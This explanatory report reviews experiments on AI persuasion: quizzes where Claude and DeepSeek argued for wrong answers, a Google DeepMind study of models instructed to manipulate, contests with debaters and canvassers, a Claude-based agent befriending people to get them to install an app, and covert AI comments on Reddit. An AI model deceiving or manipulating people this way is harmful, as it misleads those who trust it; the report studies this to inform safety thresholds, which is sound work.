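Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. They did not have time to recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment on the trivia and illusion questions that both quizzes contained. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

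DeepSeek's overall compliance rate was 62.6%, against 59.3% for the humans. The difference was not significant overall or when both argued for the right answer. DeepSeek had a clear lead only in deception, at 34.7% against 28.2%. The same human persuaders had scored 35.4% for deception when forecasting questions were included, so dropping those questions lowered the human baseline by 7 points. A threshold defined relative to humans therefore needs to specify the questions as well as the people.

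The AI models' lead over the humans also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead on the first question and lost about 1 point with each further question, leaving it about 4 points ahead on the tenth and last question. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question. The humans' success rate stayed flat. If the quiz had been longer and Claude's decline had continued at the same rate, its lead would have disappeared after about 14 questions.

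Most of the decline came from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and had presumably caught it misleading them. Their compliance then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, compared with a change from 60.0% to 59.1% when the same thing happened with a human persuader. Another possible explanation for the decline is that people tired of the AI's style, because both models repeated the same rhetorical patterns far more than humans did. Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, so the results are suggestive at best.

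The length of a test can therefore change its result. A single-question test suits a threshold for scams or election messages, where the persuader may have only one chance. For an assistant that someone consults every day, a ten-question average probably overstates the AI's advantage over people, at least if the assistant sometimes gets caught. The experiment did not measure whether participants who were persuaded still believed the wrong answers a week later.

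### Why reviews find no average difference

In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the results of experiments that directly compared language models with people. They searched for experiments up to May 2025 and kept seven studies out of 112 records, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the AI and human results divided by the spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size.

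The average was g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which is almost no difference. Claude's overall lead in the quiz was 7.6 points, and quiz takers' compliance rates had a standard deviation of about 20, so its lead was nearly 0.4 on the same scale. The quiz and the debate trial are among the seven studies, so other results must have lowered the average. About three quarters of the variation between results came from real differences between studies rather than chance.

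Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format and the subject explained why results varied between studies. None of the three was significant alone. Together they explained 82% of the variation, and single messages did much worse than conversations. But the researchers estimated six parameters from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may overfit the data. After adjustment, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

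The trouble is clear from a count of the 12 comparisons by model and format:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

The experiments tested the oldest models only on single messages and the newest only in conversations, so these data don't show whether model age or format made the difference. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its single messages were about health and its conversations were about politics.

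The humans in these comparisons also varied, and Hölbling and colleagues did not test whether this affected the results. In the quiz, they were crowd workers offered a bonus. A study of vaccination messages, which Liu and colleagues also discuss, compared messages from GPT-3 with those from a public health authority. It also asked people how effective they found the messages, which is easier to measure than a changed mind and may overstate persuasion. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, used messages by laypeople on subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had about the same small effect as those from laypeople. Bai and colleagues call everyday people a critical benchmark, and add that political consultants might have done better.

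An earlier and much larger meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), had a similar result. It pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human communicators equally persuasive overall, although AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The article came out in August 2023, five months after GPT-4, so it can include little or nothing on the models in the experiments above.

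Its results by format even suggest the opposite. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang found that AI influenced behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chat. Older chatbots were poor at conversation, which may explain the difference. But newer models don't always outperform people in conversation either. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in Hebrew in which language models only matched human partners.

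The averages compare a mixture of models, several of them very weak by current standards, with a mixture of people, so they don't contradict the positive results. A threshold applies to one model at a time. A developer who cited g = 0.02 as proof that its new model was no more persuasive than a person would be relying mainly on tests of other models, some of which couldn't respond to participants.

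### Google DeepMind's comparison with information cards

Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with information cards, rather than with human persuaders, on public policy, investments and dietary supplements. About a third of the participants read the cards, and the rest discussed the same subject with the model for at least five exchanges. Half of those who talked to the model had a version instructed to manipulate, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a simulation of misuse, and the other half had a version with only a hidden goal.

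The researchers measured actions as well as opinions. After a policy conversation, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign. In the other studies, they could stake bonus money on their chosen investment or give up some of it for a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants thought they were spending real money.

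The model did best on investments, where both versions changed more minds than the cards and led more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, both changed more opinions and led to more petition signatures, but they had no significant effect on donations. On supplements, the manipulative version made more people switch preference than the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version significantly changed what people did.

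The last result may not be due entirely to the model. The supplement cards, which quoted reviews from supposed focus groups, were unusually persuasive. Suppose 40 in 100 people change their minds after talking to a model and 20 in 100 do so after reading cards. The odds ratio is (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 2.67. If better cards persuade 35 in 100, the ratio falls to (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) = 1.24, even though the model is just as persuasive as before. A threshold stated as an odds ratio over a non-AI control is therefore easy to game, since a developer could stay below it by writing better cards.

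Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants mostly gave similar results. The debate trial included only Americans, and nearly all participants in the seven studies Hölbling and colleagues pooled came from English-speaking countries. A human baseline measured in these groups may not hold in other countries.

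For the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative cues. An AI judge, which they had checked against human ratings, looked for eight such cues in every response. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But the instructions made no significant difference to how many opinions the model changed or how many people it got to act.

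Beliefs changed more in conversations where the model vilified some group or made people doubt their surroundings, and less in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. No individual cue was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so the appeals to fear or guilt may not have caused the smaller change in belief. The model may have turned to them when a participant was already resisting.

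Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of mind as a success, including one that came from honest argument, so a large persuasive effect in their study doesn't prove that the model manipulated anyone.

### How old the models are

All of these models are now old. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from March 2023. The quiz used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek v3 came out that December. Even Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has successors.

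An older model's success is better evidence about current models than an older model's failure. GPT-3's failure to beat laypeople in 2021 or 2022 is very little evidence of how a model released in 2026 would perform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success is more informative because its successors are unlikely to have lost the ability, although their developers may have trained them to refuse such tasks more often.

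It is less certain how much better the successors are. Liu and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. But in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that making models larger helped less and less when they wrote a single political message of about 200 words. The researchers suspected that longer conversations might bring out abilities that short messages could not, and noted that developers had probably not trained the leading models to persuade. Such training could make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

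## Controlled experiments against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Newer AI models are also more persuasive than highly skilled people, at least in text conversations. Most of the evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments with six models between October 2025 and May 2026. The models changed opinions more than tournament winners, champion debaters or professional canvassers did. This advantage over the best human group disappeared only when the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off.

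### Two earlier contests

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built for formal debate, debated preschool subsidies with Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion and world finalist. The audience voted before and after. Support for Project Debater's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. Yet 58% of the audience thought the AI's content was more enriching, against 20% for Natarajan. The result does not support the claim that AI was more persuasive than a champion, but a single debate is weak evidence, and a side that starts with 79% has far more support to lose than to gain.

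Seven years later, a general-purpose model did about as well as experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against a pool of 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate, picking a winner and scoring both sides on 11 qualities. Llama won 51.2% of the time, which probably means 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with them on most points of substance, including evidence and convincingness.

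The win rate and the ranking measure how well the raters thought each side debated, not how far it changed their minds. Belluzzo and colleagues also asked for the raters' own opinions before and after, and these tended to move towards whichever side the rater had picked as the winner, human or AI. It's unclear whether good arguments moved the raters, or whether raters who had moved for some other reason decided that their new side must have won. Raters also read both sides, while someone talking to a canvasser or a chatbot usually hears only one.

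### How the new contest worked

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions directly, using the before-and-after ratings and neutral-chat control group described earlier. Each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals, and each rating averaged scores on three 0–100 scales. When a persuadee arrived online, software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in at the time, or the control group. Persuader and persuadee then took turns writing, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human, and didn't ask them to guess.

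The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. The first experiment compared AI with random laypeople, tournament winners and elite debaters. The second brought back 43 of the 56 debaters after coaching, the third tested canvassers, and the fourth measured donations instead of opinions.

The researchers chose the tournament winners through a four-round contest over three weeks. The entrants had 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of persuadees, and the most persuasive entrants advanced from each round.

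The payments were meant to keep the skilled groups motivated. Tournament winners earned £24 an hour and canvassers £140, and the best four in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effect as a fraction of the AI's. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50. The debaters had 21 days' notice and held about five practice conversations each. They chose the ten proposals by voting for those they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same ones.

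The researchers helped the AI too, by instructing it to persuade with information. That instruction came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which Simon (2026) summarises in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models, and the models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person's attitudes and background made little difference. The AI in the contest was therefore using a strategy already known to work, while the people it competed against mostly had to find their own.

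### AI's lead over each group

All figures in the table are percentage points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Human group | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
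| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points (4.7 + 8.2), which is 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did and about 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did before coaching.

The skilled groups' results were closer to one another than to the AI's. Canvassers who had held thousands of doorstep conversations did no better than members of the public who had won an online tournament, and the intervals for canvassers, tournament winners and uncoached debaters overlap heavily. For this task, whether a threshold refers to skilled humans or laypeople therefore matters considerably more than which skilled humans it refers to.

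The AI's lead over elite debaters depends on the calculation. The 4.6 points in the table come from a statistical model that pools the three opinion experiments. When the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead was 6.0 points (4.6 to 7.4). The 4.1-point lead over coached debaters comes from this second method, so it should be compared with the 6.0-point lead before coaching. The AI is clearly ahead on both estimates, but a policy that required action at a five-point lead over elite debaters would have to specify the calculation, because only the second method puts the lead above five points.

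The AI led on all ten proposals and in 45 of 49 subgroups of persuadees. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, perhaps because those who already agreed could not move much further toward it.

### The best individuals

Because group averages can hide a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each layperson and debater in the first two experiments. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, since each coached debater has one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

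These estimates include the correction for luck described earlier. It moves estimates most strongly towards the group average for people with few conversations, and the debaters had only about 18 each before coaching. If the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 18 has a standard error of 20 ÷ √18 = 4.7 points, about as large as the AI's lead. That makes it hard to tell a brilliant persuader from a lucky one, so the correction lowers the estimates for both.

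When the researchers repeated the analysis without the correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results (318 × 0.05), so these three are probably due to chance.

The researchers also calculated that a new recruit to any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. That figure depends on the assumption that persuasive ability follows a bell curve, whose width they had to estimate from noisy data.

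For the uncoached debaters, the estimated width was zero, so the researchers substituted the average across all the groups, 0.7 points. The analysis is good evidence that people as persuasive as the AI are rare in these groups, but much weaker evidence that no such person exists, which a threshold based on the best individual would require.

### Coaching the debaters

Players of some board games have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. The researchers gave the 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. Debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

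The debaters partly copied the AI, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Because all the returning debaters received the coaching, any real gain could also have come from practice.

A debater might improve more by training against the AI for a year instead of eight hours. This would be a problem for a relative threshold, because the human baseline could rise after a policy had set it.

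### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The unrestricted AI had an advantage in speed and length. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers added a restricted AI with a target of 51 words per message and an average delay of 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted each model's target every day to bring its overall average to 51 words. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the planned sample, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. Across the whole experiment, the restricted AI averaged 55 words per message and the coached debaters averaged 59.

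With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That interval is narrow enough to suggest that the two were about equally persuasive. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one (2.8 to 5.5).

The restricted AI still tied with the strongest human group in the study, even though that group had two rounds of paid preparation. It was probably well ahead of ordinary people, by about 4 points, since the unrestricted AI beat random laypeople by 8.2 points and the restriction reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. That estimate is rough because it combines results from different experiments.

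### The dispute over equal speed

The choice between the tie and the 4.1-point lead depends on what a threshold is for. Matching speed and length makes sense in a test of skill with words, because if two persuaders write the same amount, the one that changes more minds has chosen its words better. On this test, the AI was no better than a well-prepared debater. The result gives little sign of the AI some people worry about, one that discovers arguments no human could think of.

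Limiting the AI to a human's output makes less sense in a test of its likely influence. Nobody who uses an AI for persuasion has to make it wait 92 seconds, and high throughput is one of the main reasons to use it. OpenAI's original persuasion levels were about this kind of cheap mass production, so the limit removes part of the ability that the threshold is meant to cover.

The experiment also made the humans slower than they might have been. To keep out AI-generated text, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker or a call-centre agent can often paste in a prepared answer. So "human speed" here means the speed of someone writing every message from scratch. A third version of the test, in which people could use their own prepared material, might have narrowed the gap by making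 the humans faster.

Speech would also narrow the gap in word count. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, but people speak at around 150. In 95 seconds a debater could say nearly 240 words, not far short of the AI's 294, and an AI on the phone couldn't talk much faster without becoming hard to follow. The restricted test may therefore be a better guide to phone calls and the unrestricted one to text chats. This is only a guess from speaking rates, and spoken conversation differs from text in many other ways.

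### More claims, accurate or not

The researchers think AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information. An automated system counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

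Persuadees' ratings are consistent with this. The restriction took about 12 points off their scores for both the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned. Their scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the restricted AI more humanlike.

Claims also mattered more than length when the researchers included both in the same analysis. Words of total certainty accounted for part of Claude's lead in the quiz described in the previous section, but they did not explain the AI's lead here, because the AI used fewer of them than the humans did. The humans' use of stories or questions instead of facts did not explain it either, because their conversations were equally persuasive whichever approach they relied on.

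The number of claims can't fully explain the differences in persuasion, though. The debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 extra claims, which implies a rise from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. If each doubling added as much persuasion as it appears to between the restricted and unrestricted AI, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else about their messages made up the difference. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the link with persuasion is a correlation.

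Accuracy seems to have mattered very little to persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with a change of mind as accurate ones. Persuadees' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones.

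A false claim may be a mistake, so this doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. But persuadees gave little sign of noticing the difference, so their suspicion would have done little to hinder a persuader who did want to deceive them.

### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment involved real money because persuadees can change an opinion without giving anything up. They talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well because their company had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, with instructions to explain what a donation would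 achieve.

Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The AI thus increased average donations by about three times as much as the canvassers did. The difference in total money collected was proportionally smaller because people in the control group donated too. If the control group gave 40 pence on average, the canvassers would have collected 46.6 pence per person and the AI 61.3, about a third more.

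This result is stronger than Google DeepMind's, whose model had no significant effect on donations to political campaigns. The recipients and study designs differ too much to say why. Participants here were also giving from a £1 bonus they had just received, which is much easier than giving about £36.50, the average amount AppcoUK's past donors had given the charity.

### What remained after several months

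In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees to answer the same questions again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

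The AI's lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). The ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect grew to nearly five (1.9 versus 0.4), but that ratio means little when the human effect might be zero. This is one reason to be wary of thresholds stated as a multiple of human performance.

The researchers found no evidence that the effect on donations lasted. About four and a half months later, they gave persuadees from the fourth experiment another £1. People who had talked to the AI donated 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

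The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, and many persuadees didn't return for it. In the opinion experiments, those who had talked to AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to humans, so dropouts are less likely to explain the remaining lead. A policy on single votes or payments could reasonably be based on the immediate effect, while one on lasting changes in public opinion should probably be based on the 1.9 points. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

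### Attention, trust and other kinds of expert

The persuadees were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and most of the criticism concerns this. Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models in the study, calls the results "definitive" in *Import AI 462*. Simon accepts the results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

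Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". He looked for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and found hardly any. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. If everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points (0.017 × 12.9).

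His other election evidence is weaker than the low reply rate. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. But adverts made with AI don't show how persuasive AI is in conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The low reply rate limits how much harm a persuasive AI can do through unsolicited messages, although human canvassers also have to find someone willing to talk. It is less relevant to chatbots that people already choose to consult.

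The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. People often discuss politics with friends or health with their doctor, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have no advantage over someone a person already trusts. The study also didn't test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who may be more persuasive than debaters and canvassers.

One small experiment tested another kind of expert and allowed more time to build trust. According to El Destape's *El lado oscuro de la IA*, a press report, researchers from four universities had a Claude-based agent and an experienced human scammer each spend a week befriending 22 people, who thought they were in a study of online friendship, and then ask them to install an app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the scammer 18% (about four). With so few participants and apparently only one scammer, this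 is weak evidence about scammers in general, but it doesn't support the idea that humans regain the lead when they have time to build a relationship.

The largest gap in the main study is that it didn't test voice or video. Canvassers normally work face to face, where tone, appearance and rapport can help them, and earlier field experiments found that long doorstep conversations can change attitudes durably. The 19 canvassers in this study could only type. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two reasons to doubt that speech would have helped the human persuaders much. One set of experiments found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another found that attentive, nonjudgmental listening added nothing to the effect of video conversations, but neither compared people with AI.

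## Evidence from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum

Most of the people being persuaded in these controlled experiments were paid volunteers discussing topics the researchers chose. ChangeMyView users post their own opinions for others to challenge, and they read the replies without being paid. OpenAI and the University of Zurich team both used the forum to compare AI with human members. OpenAI placed its models at about the 80th to 90th percentile, while the Zurich team placed its best system at the 99th. OpenAI ranked individual messages and the Zurich team ranked people, which could explain much of the gap. The Zurich figures are also much less certain, because the team decided not to publish after an outcry over experimenting on forum users without their consent.

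### Posts, comments and deltas

ChangeMyView has almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion with reasons for it, and other users try to change the poster's mind. Under the forum's rules, a direct reply to the post must challenge at least part of the opinion, while replies to other comments can say anything.

Posters award a delta at the moment a comment changes their view, so it is a more natural measure than a rating scale, but also a cruder one. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, describes the delta as a yes-or-no signal from one person that almost certainly misses smaller shifts. A delta also does not always mean that the poster switched sides. In one thread, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta to someone who suggested paying all teachers more. Delta rates cannot be converted into percentage points of persuasive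 effect because there is no control group.

Deltas are rare partly because posts attract so many comments. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses an archive from before 2016 with 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments, or about 61 comments per post. If every poster had given exactly one delta, only 1 ÷ 61 = 1.6% of comments would have earned one. The human success rate is also low partly because many comments are asides that were never likely to change anyone's mind.

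### OpenAI's test on archived posts

OpenAI (2024) described its test in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 model. The company collected old ChangeMyView posts and human replies it considered persuasive, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters read a post with one reply, either a person's or a model's, and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades.

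OpenAI defined a model's percentile as the chance that a random reply from the model would get a higher grade than a random human reply. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, reportedly scored in the 38th percentile. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles, and OpenAI later reported the same range for o3-mini. None of them passed the 95th percentile, above which OpenAI would call performance "clear superhuman performance". The company rated o1 and o3-mini Medium for persuasion and said that they did not outperform top human writers.

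The raters judged how persuasive a reply looked, but the replies were written to change the poster's opinion, not the raters'. A rater can therefore find an argument persuasive even if it would not have changed the poster's mind.

How impressive the 80th percentile is also depends on which human replies OpenAI chose, and the company didn't explain what it meant by "persuasive". If it kept only replies that had won a delta, it compared the models with roughly the best 3% of human comments, and the score is remarkable. The score is much less remarkable if the filter was looser. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content, so the training data may have included some of these threads and their deltas, which may have helped the models.

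### The Zurich field experiment

The Zurich team posted AI-written comments on the live forum from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's extended abstract, sets out the procedure. A model first screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three versions of the AI:

- Generic: the AI saw only the title and text of the post.
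- Personalization: the AI also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments.
- Community Aligned: the AI was a copy of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The Generic and Personalization versions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

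For every post, the AI wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. Few people on the forum are likely to write 16 replies and post the best, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the AI's writing and the selection. This is reasonable for estimating what a determined user of AI could achieve, because such a user could easily produce 16 drafts.

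The team commented on 1,061 posts, dropped those that later disappeared from the forum and analysed the remaining 478.

| Version | Comments that won a delta (95% confidence interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% (13% to 25%) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% (5% to 14%) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
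| Human baseline | 2.7% (2% to 3%) | – | – |

"All users" means everyone who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. At the average success rate, earning 30 deltas takes about 1,100 comments (30 ÷ 0.027), so some experts may simply have commented more than other users without being more persuasive. The team claimed that its AI had surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness", but about 2% of the experts had a higher success rate than the AI's best version, according to the team's own figures.

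The Personalization and Generic rates are almost the same, so guessing at the poster's personal details made no measurable difference. This fits the corrected result of the GPT-4 debate trial, in which the benefit of personal data was no longer statistically significant. The weak result for Community Aligned is more surprising. Training on successful human comments may have brought the AI's persuasiveness closer to the human level, but the cause is unclear because this version also used one model while the others used three.

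### Ranking messages and ranking people

OpenAI and the Zurich team used different judges and different human comments, so their percentiles would probably have differed anyway. But the Zurich results show that the choice between ranking messages and ranking people can produce a large gap by itself.

If a random comment by the Personalization version is paired with a random human comment, the AI's comment wins a delta and the human's doesn't in 0.18 × 0.973 = 17.5% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.82 × 0.027 = 2.2%. The remaining 80.3% are ties, nearly all because neither comment won a delta. If a tie counts as half a win, the AI's win rate is 17.5 + (80.3 ÷ 2), or about 58%. The same AI is thus at the 99th percentile of people but the 58th percentile of comments. Excluding ties raises its win rate to 89% (17.5 ÷ 19.7), which is within the range OpenAI reported for its models.

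The two rankings differ because the success of a single comment depends heavily on luck, such as whether the poster is in a mood to concede. A person's success rate is an average over at least 30 comments, which cancels out much of the luck. Most people's rates then fall close to zero, so an AI with a rate of 18% is ahead of nearly all of them.

The same thing can happen with OpenAI's five-point grades. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose persuasiveness follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point between comments by the same person and 0.5 points between people's averages. An AI whose comments vary as much as a person's but are 1.2 points better on average would be more persuasive on average than 99% of people, but its comments would beat human comments only 79% of the time.

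A very good human writer would look even less impressive on this test. Someone better than 98% of people would be about 1 point above average, and their comments would beat only 75% of other people's. So a model at the 80th percentile of messages could already be more persuasive than nearly everyone on the forum. In this example, a model would need a lead of about 2.5 points to pass the 95th-percentile mark, and practically no human would come close to that. To conclude that o1 did not outperform top human writers, OpenAI needed to score top human writers on the same test, but it reported no such scores.

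The two percentiles would be closer together if writers differed more from one another and each writer's own comments differed less. OpenAI could settle how far apart they are by publishing how much its raters' grades varied between writers and among each writer's own comments.

### Deleted posts and other denominators

The Zurich team dropped deleted posts, which removed 55% of its sample. Posters who leave their posts up are probably more engaged, and so more likely to give deltas, which would inflate the AI's success rate. This wouldn't matter much if the team also dropped human comments on deleted posts, but whether it did is unclear from the abstract. In the worst case, the human baseline included those comments and none of them won a delta. If they made up 55% of human comments, the human rate on surviving posts would be 2.7 ÷ 0.45 = 6%. The Personalization version would then be 3 times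 as successful as people instead of 6.7 times.

The AI's rate is also lower when calculated from a larger count of comments. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts earned 137 deltas on 1,783 comments. The following table compares the possible denominators. It assumes that the three versions had equal numbers of posts, which implies about 70 deltas in the analysed sample.

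| What is counted | Deltas | Comments | Success rate | Multiple of the 2.7% human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the team analysed | about 70 | 478 | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| All 1,061 posts, if the deleted ones yielded no deltas | about 70 | 1,061 | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| All the AI's comments | 137 | 1,783 | 7.7% | 2.8 |
| All comments outside the analysed sample | about 67 | 1,305 | 5.1% | 1.9 |

The AI did about three times as well in the analysed sample as outside it. Many of the comments outside the sample were on deleted posts, where the poster may never have read them, and some may have been follow-up replies or come from an earlier phase of the project. The AI did better than the average human commenter on every count, but its success rate could be anywhere from about two to more than five times as high, depending on which comments are counted.

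The human baseline has other weaknesses. *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person'*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, criticises the team for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Bots could distort the result in either direction. If some posters were bots, the AI was partly persuading other software. If some of the "human" comments were AI-written, as seems likely by 2024, the baseline may be higher than people alone would have achieved. The archive from before 2016 avoids this problem because language models could not have written any of it.

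Some of the team's choices favoured the humans. The team counted only direct replies, which must at least disagree with the post, and credited each reply with any delta that appeared in the discussion beneath it. The AI could have benefited from replying quickly, since posters may be more receptive to early comments, but the team reported that its results held when it adjusted for response time.

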